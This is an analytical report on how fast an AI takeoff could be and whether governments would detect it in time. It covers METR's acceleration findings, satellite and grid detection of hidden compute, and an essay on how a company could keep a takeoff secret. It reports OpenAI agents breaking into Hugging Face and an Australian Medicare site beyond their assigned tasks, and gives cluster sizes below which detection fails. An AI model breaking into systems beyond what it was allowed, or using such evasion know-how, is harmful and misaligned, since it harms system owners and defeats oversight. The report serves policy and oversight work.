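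The rate is much lower in small experiments. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or a little less than twofold a year. The study left out the later stages of training, where companies have recently made large gains. The low rate could also mean that many algorithms help only at large scale, as Davidson's critics suspect.

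Progress seems to have accelerated more than once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one acceleration of about 90 per cent to April 2024. This speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. AI was doing little AI research at the time, so an acceleration does not by itself show that the feedback loop has begun.

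Another acceleration appeared in 2026, in the pretraining loss that OpenAI published for its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025. Capabilities were not necessarily growing seven times as fast. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. His main example, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), is that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

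The most direct evidence about the feedback loop comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems and had unusual access to Anthropic's internal records. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

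Readers cannot check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to interpret what they saw.

METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half. He argues that as AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that this compute would have produced some of the acceleration. If he is right, the loop depends on a supply of chips that AI cannot yet increase quickly, and extrapolating from the past year would underestimate how long the takeoff would last.

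### The November 2026 forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has built a mathematical model of how automation might speed up AI research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines one milestone, the Automated Coder, as AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. The next milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, for which the company would rather fire all its human researchers than keep the world's best ones and have no AI. After that comes AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

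In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Under the equation Tadepalli uses, the same speed-up would take 2.6 times as much research labour if compute stayed the same. Lifland and colleagues now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

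These date forecasts also imply something about duration. The Superhuman AI Researcher had not arrived when the group published its forecast on 10 November 2026, so if AI beats top experts before 2028, the gap between the two milestones must be less than 14 months. The group's forecast therefore implies a chance of at least 35 to 65 per cent that the gap will be that short. The update also applies a simple model of Davidson's, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if a software explosion happens.

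The most important assumption is that METR's estimate is right and that AI caused most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues' own model is another weak point. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. They have several possible explanations for the error but no firm conclusion. Since the model was so wrong about the start of the loop, it could also be wrong about how the loop continues, in either direction.

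The expected start has moved much more than these estimates of length. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November the whole group expected the next milestone in 2027. An earlier start leaves governments less time to prepare, but it does not by itself make the takeoff shorter. If chips were scarce, a takeoff that started in 2027 could last years, longer than one that started in 2035 with plentiful chips and finished in months. But evidence that AI is already speeding up research is a reason to expect both an earlier start and a faster takeoff.

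### Why the effects could take decades

Better AI changes a hospital, a factory or a government only when people there change how they work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organisational change will limit the speed of AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. So they can accept much of what the forecasters say about recent progress and still expect society to change slowly.

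Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, but companies still have to test them on people, and clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat that delay as permanent, and they want researchers to find out whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. If regulators can work differently, governments could shorten the delay without further progress in AI.

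In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI would take decades to transform the economy and society. They found that in fields where mistakes endanger people, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Similarly, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around them, which took decades.

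Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would not necessarily slow the research loop, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day the model finishes training. A few other uses of AI also need hardly any adoption. For example, a government with a much better system for breaking into computers could use it without reforming any other institution. But AI companies need chips, electricity and revenue from the rest of the economy. If customers adopt AI slowly, the companies may not be able to afford the compute for the next round of experiments.

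Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to running AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models because they take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously and want early warning of it.

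Those rejections do not contradict METR's findings, because AI could double the pace of a company's progress by writing code and running experiments while people still chose which questions to study. The disagreement is about whether AI will learn to choose good questions soon after it learns to program. If it does, people will stop being a bottleneck and the takeoff could be short. Otherwise, people will keep limiting the pace, as compute does now.

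### The estimates compared

The recent forecasts of a fast takeoff suggest that AI would take roughly a year to go from human-level research ability to far beyond it, with a real chance of several years or of only a few months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AI Futures Project relies partly on METR's estimate and on Davidson's model. The decades in the last row refer to the time AI needs to transform society, so they could be right even if AI became superintelligent within a year.

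| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Central estimate | Range | Most important assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level general AI | AI far beyond all of humanity | None | Minutes to centuries | How hard the AI is to improve |
| Christiano, 2018 | World output starts to double in four years | World output doubles in one year | Slow takeoff expected | About four years or more if slow | Weaker AI is already very useful |
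| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of cognitive work | AI can do all of it | 3 years | 10% chance of under 3 months; 20% chance of over 10 years | Extra compute needed for the second milestone |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI does all AI research | Several years of progress made | Over 3 years of progress in under a year (60% chance) | Over 10 years of progress in under a year (20% chance) | The value of r |
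| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Full coding automation | Superintelligence | About a year | About 18 months at 65% of the scenario's pace | AI soon learns to choose experiments |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | About even odds of under 14 months | Upper end open | METR's estimate is right |
| Cotra, November 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Under a year, by naive extrapolation | Not given | The acceleration compounds |
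| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Useful AI exists | It has transformed the economy and society | Decades | Not given | People and organisations change slowly |

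## Whether governments would notice an AI takeoff in time

If an AI takeoff lasted a year, a government that moved as fast as the United States did in 1949 would make its first decision about five months into it. A government with a two-year lag would miss the whole takeoff. But nearly all the historical lags come from governments watching foreign states. An AI takeoff could happen at a company in the government's own country, and officials could question that company if they knew what to ask.

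### The arithmetic

Suppose an AI takeoff lasts for time T, and a government needs time L from the start of the takeoff to detect it and begin responding. When the response begins, a fraction L/T of the takeoff has passed. If L is greater than T, the takeoff ends before the response begins.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Truman announced the test 25 days later and decided on the hydrogen bomb 130 days after that, so L, the lag from test to decision, was 155 days. A lag of two years is somewhat shorter than the median program lag in the earlier cases, even when that lag is measured from construction or full approval. A lag of fifteen years is roughly how long the Soviet germ-weapons network stayed hidden after Biopreparat was founded. The two-year and fifteen-year figures cover only detection, so including a response would lengthen them slightly.

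| Lag | Three-month takeoff | One-year takeoff | Five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 days | 1.7 (over for 2 months) | 0.42 (7 months left) | 0.08 (about 4½ years left) |
| 2 years | 8 (over for 21 months) | 2 (over for a year) | 0.4 (3 years left) |
| 15 years | 60 (over for almost 15 years) | 15 (over for 14 years) | 3 (over for 10 years) |

Governments have occasionally been faster. Kennedy announced the quarantine of Cuba 44 days after the first missiles arrived, which is about half the length of a three-month takeoff.

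How much capability grows during the lag matters as well as how long the lag lasts. If capability doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in the L days before policy begins. One recent estimate puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at sixfold a year, which makes d about 141 days, so efficiency would roughly double during the 155-day lag. If a takeoff cut d to a month, efficiency would grow about 34-fold in the same time. Over a two-year lag, it would grow 36-fold at the first rate and about 17-million-fold at the second. The formula isn't meaningful for a fifteen-year lag, because software would reach its limits long before then.

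These calculations assume a steady pace, but a takeoff might accelerate. In a one-year takeoff of ten doublings, each lasting 71 per cent as long as the one before (the case where r is 2), only about one and a half doublings would have happened by day 155. This is better than the 42 per cent in the table, because most of the growth would still be ahead when policy began. But the last five doublings would take only eight weeks, so a government that spent another 130 days arguing over its second decision would probably make it too late.

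The detection time in 1949 was also counted from an explosion, whose date analysts could work out afterwards. An AI takeoff may have no such date. METR, for example, could only narrow the speed-up at Anthropic to between 1.3 and 3 times.

### What outsiders can see

A large AI data centre is easier to find than a secret reactor because its chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment has to stand on the roof or around the building. Researchers at Epoch AI use satellite pictures to identify the type of cooling, count the fans and estimate how much power the site uses, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. They also read building permits and other local documents. They estimated that Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, uses 691 megawatts and has cost $18 billion to build so far.

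The method has limits even when nobody is hiding a site. The true cooling capacity can be half or twice the estimate, depending on how fast the fans run. In November 2025 the map covered about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI also warns that even a perfect analysis of a building may leave researchers "in the dark about who uses it", because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power under deals that are sometimes secret.

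Power readings reveal a little about what the chips are doing. Training a model and running a finished one produce different patterns of power use. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports distinguishing the two using measurements from the grid outside the site. This would help a government enforce a ban on training. It would help less in detecting a takeoff, because thousands of AI systems doing research would be finished models running, much like a chatbot answering customers.

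AI therefore resembles two of the historical groups. Its buildings are like the nuclear plants, several of which American analysts found before they began operating. Analysts could spot those plants because the construction was unusual and in odd places. AI companies, however, regularly announce new data centres, and most of the construction would come before the takeoff, so a new one would be weak evidence that a takeoff had begun.

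AI activity inside the buildings is more like the software cases, where governments took ten months to four and a half years to recognise a working program. The closest case may be the centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, which North Korea hid inside a building that analysts already knew about.

Secret software usually came to light through outside use, which a company could avoid by keeping its best AI for its own research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that such internal use could delay the wider effects on society, which most officials would notice first.

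### How small a hidden project could be

A government might also be unaware of a project's buildings. Researchers usually measure the size of such projects in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and count each newer chip as several H100s.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. A site of 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single test, in which a program searching satellite pictures found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites.

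Those findings assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

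Governments might not detect a large AI project from its power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts, roughly the output of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could even put 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only under demanding conditions. Such a data center would be easiest to detect during construction, because few factories make the pressure vessels and few ships lay the power cables.

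AI research needs far fewer chips than training a leading model does. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new algorithms behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large models from 2024, with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all chip clusters that small, and judges AI research harder to detect than past weapons programs.

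However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project trying to overtake the leading companies would need more chips, which would make it easier to find. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, few enough for an intelligence agency to follow the most important ones. Following researchers will no longer help to find a hidden project if AI takes over the research, because the project would then need only chips.

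Parshall is more hopeful about finding small sites. Sixteen H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts day and night, about as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use much less power at night, so a steady load of this size on its own meter stands out. The Canadian utility BC Hydro faced a similar problem with cannabis growers who stole electricity. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using roughly as much power as 16 H100s. The utility cut annual theft by more than 80 per cent by comparing readings from different points on its network.

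A careful operator could instead hide the chips behind the meter of a large factory. Inspectors would then have to visit possible hosts, and in many of Parshall's scenarios they would need about 30,000 visits, roughly as many as American workplace safety inspectors make in a year. The method also needs detailed data from the whole national grid, which a government can collect at home but not from a rival. It does not cover sites that generate their own power.

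Parshall aims to find hidden projects within two years. A training run that takes too long is not worth starting, because somebody who starts later with better chips and algorithms will overtake it. The longest run worth starting, in years, is

1 ÷ (growth in chip performance per dollar + growth in algorithmic efficiency + growth in spending)

with each growth rate expressed as the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. If a treaty held the three to 6, 50 and 3 per cent a year, the answer would be about two years. At the recent rates that Parshall cites, with chips improving by 37 per cent a year and algorithms threefold, it is less than nine months, even if spending does not grow at all. In a takeoff it would be shorter still. A two-year search therefore suits a world that has already slowed AI down, and would be too slow for one that has not.

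Better algorithms also make AI training harder to detect by reducing the hardware it needs. Parshall calculates that a run of 10^27 operations spread over two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, well within what satellites can find. But most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. A two-year run of 10^26 operations would need roughly a tenth as many chips and about 3 megawatts, which is below the limit in the satellite test. This is a minimum, because the experiments leading up to such a run would require more chips.

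| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | How detectable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | Difficult to hide, but not impossible | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*; Koopmanschap and Barten |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Satellites usually find it if nobody is hiding it | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling looks like that of many ordinary buildings | Koopmanschap and Barten |
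| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a shipping container | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| 16 | 26 kilowatts | Stands out on its own meter, but not behind a factory's | Parshall |
| Under 8 | Under 13 kilowatts | No known method finds all such clusters | Scher; power scaled from Parshall |

### Whether a company could keep a takeoff secret

A well-known company could also try to hide a takeoff. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay posted on an effective altruism forum, argues that this would be feasible. (An intelligence explosion is a fast takeoff in which AI does the AI research.) The essay calls this scenario "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

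A company would have several motives to keep a takeoff secret. If it showed that its AI had begun to improve itself, its competitors might race harder and foreign spies would try to steal the model. Its own government might shut the project down or take it over. The company would also have less need to sell its best model, since the most valuable use of that model would be to build the next one.

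The essay argues that leaks would become less likely because AI workers would replace most employees. This is its answer to the usual objection that hundreds of employees would know and some would talk. An AI system cannot leave the building, and its employer can read everything it writes and erase its memory. A few senior scientists could direct thousands of such workers. The company could also keep its other employees in separate teams, use AI to watch their computers, and move likely whistleblowers to less sensitive work.

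Money is another obstacle to keeping an AI project secret, because companies raise billions of dollars by showing investors popular products. The essay uses $10 billion to $100 billion as a working estimate of the cost, but considers $70 million to $2 trillion plausible. Three energy companies paid for the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia without government money, so private companies can finance something this large. An AI company could also keep selling weaker models while using its best one internally. These points seem reasonable, but unlike investors in a gas field, investors in a secret AI project would have to either trust the company without knowing what they were paying for or learn the secret, and each one who learned it could leak it.

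One commenter on the essay argued that a secret lead over rivals would be worth less than it seems, because cheap models already do much of the work of expensive ones. The commenter also thought that only the largest companies were likely to make a sudden leap, so governments would know which one or two to watch. The essay's author expected perhaps three companies to be attempting it at once, which is still few enough to watch.

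Foreign intelligence agencies, particularly China's, might also discover the project. That would weaken the case for secrecy, but it would not inform the company's own government or the public.

Leaks seem the strongest reason to expect governments to notice in time, since insiders exposed so many of the historical programs. But an insider would have to convince people quickly. The essay imagines an employee announcing online that the intelligence explosion has started, and expects most readers to dismiss it as hype. Commenters replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the AI doing research by itself or a large file of internal messages. The author then became somewhat more optimistic that insiders could make credible claims. Officials would still need time to check them. Vladimir Pasechnik told the truth, yet British and American leaders took up to six months to hear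 enough from him to authorise a protest.

Whistleblowers also need protection. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering probably the best ways to find covert projects, and suggests copying an American financial regulator that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, protects some whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final law mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A programmer who noticed that AI had taken over the team's research might not be protected.

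The events of 2026 suggest that the essay overestimates how well a company can control its AI workers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, reported that the models involved included an "internal prototype". Outsiders learned something about an unreleased model because it had attacked somebody else's computers. Misbehaving AI might expose a secret project in the same way, but a project with obedient AI would be harder to notice.

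Companies have so far been more open than feared in the essay, since Anthropic let METR study its research. But Anthropic did this voluntarily and decided which evidence to redact.

### Companies that a government can question

The biggest difference from the historical cases is that some governments have legal power over the developers. To learn about Israel's reactor at Dimona, the US government had to photograph the site, question travellers and wait for a nuclear engineer to come home. It can demand documents from an American AI company, interview its staff and station inspectors in its offices. If it did so continuously, the lag in detecting a takeoff could in principle be a few days.

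Legal power has not always kept leaders informed, though. Soviet officials misled Gorbachev about their germ weapons, and American officials did not fully brief Truman on the atomic bomb until he was president. In both cases, those who knew had reasons to keep the secret, and the leaders did not know enough to ask the right questions. Officials could similarly ask an AI company whether its models were safe, get an honest answer, and still not learn that its research had doubled in speed.

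The advantage is also limited to very few countries. Most of the strongest AI companies are American, so for nearly every other government a takeoff would probably happen abroad. If a Chinese company or ministry started a takeoff first, the United States would be in the same position and would have to rely on spies and satellites again.

American spies may not be ready to notice an AI takeoff. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's own journal, former case officer Mulligan (2026) argues that officers without training in AI will fail to recognise useful information about it and so will not report it. Mulligan wants every officer to have basic training and to look for, among other things, incidents of lost control and information on how the most advanced models perform. An embassy made a similar mistake when it filed a clue about the Dimona reactor under general research.

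Mulligan also sees an opportunity, because many people who work on AI have doubts about it and might be willing to talk. But AI will make them harder to meet safely, because a security service can use it to search camera footage for signs of a secret meeting. A dishonest source can also use it to invent convincing reports. Human sources did more than anything else to shorten the historical lags, so a government that relied on them to detect a takeoff could find them less effective by the time it needed them.

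### The breach that Australia learned about in September

Governments have already had to wait to learn what AI companies' systems did. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

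Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach and the response to it, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research medical spending. After failing to get private data from another health agency, the agent found a way into the Medicare site without a password and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after going back over "billions" of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Staff found the email during a routine check the next day and confirmed on 15 September that the site had a security flaw.

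The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and its cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI apologised within a week. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it admitted that it should have handled its response better.

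| Step | From | To | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI documents the breach | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | At most 54 days | Information Age |
| OpenAI tells the agency | By 12 August | 10 September | At least 29 days | Information Age |
| Agency confirms the flaw | 10 September | 15 September | 5 days | Information Age |
| Prime minister's office hears (processing lag) | 10 September | About 19 September | 9 days | Information Age |
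| Total detection lag | 19 June | About 19 September | About 92 days | Information Age |
| Public disclosure | 19 June | 23 September | 96 days | Information Age; Smalley and Greig |

The total delay of about 92 days is as long as the shortest takeoff in the first table. The government caused only about a tenth of that delay, although its record elsewhere is not much better than OpenAI's. An audit found that Services Australia took 50 days or more to report 117 of its 165 notifiable data breaches to the privacy regulator, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

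Governments can react quickly once a company discloses an incident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, and the Australian Signals Directorate issued a public notice about it three days later. At that point the directorate did not know that another agent had already broken into an Australian government site, and apparently OpenAI did not know either.

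### What reporting deadlines would change

Three American states now require the largest AI developers to report incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares their laws. California's SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives it 72 hours.

Both deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident. If California's deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, and OpenAI first learned of it on 12 August, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before the actual email. New York's deadline would have fallen on 15 August, 26 days before the email. That would still have been 57 days after the breach, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its own agent had done. A strict deadline shortens only the delay after the company knows,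 and better monitoring inside the company would have saved more time.

The law also has to cover the incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. As passed in 2025, the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

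### What an incident report would show about a capability jump

Officials can learn from an incident report that a model can do something they did not expect. The agent that entered the Medicare site was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. If the incident had been reported promptly, the Australian government would have known in June that an unreleased system could find and exploit a flaw in a government website when its only assignment was to research medical spending. Intelligence agencies studying foreign weapons have often had less evidence than that.

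But one incident shows only that a model can do at least that much. It does not show how fast the company's research is going, how much of that research AI does, or whether the next model will be far stronger. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, because it may rise when models become more capable, when safeguards weaken, or when companies search their records more carefully. OpenAI documented the June breach only in a later review of its records, so a count of incidents by report date would have put it in the wrong season.

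A takeoff might also produce no incidents. If a company's AI systems did exactly what it wanted and stayed on its own computers, they could double the speed of its research several times without causing anything the law requires it to report. The lack of reports would then falsely reassure officials, much as the lack of firm evidence about Soviet germ weapons reassured sceptics in the 1980s.

Regular reports on a company's internal use of AI would come closer to what officials need. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from such use, by default every three months. But these summaries don't measure research speed, and they could come too late. If a company's research suddenly accelerated at a random moment, the next summary would arrive six weeks later on average and three months later at worst. That delay would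 hardly matter in a five-year takeoff, but in a three-month takeoff the summary could arrive as the takeoff ended.
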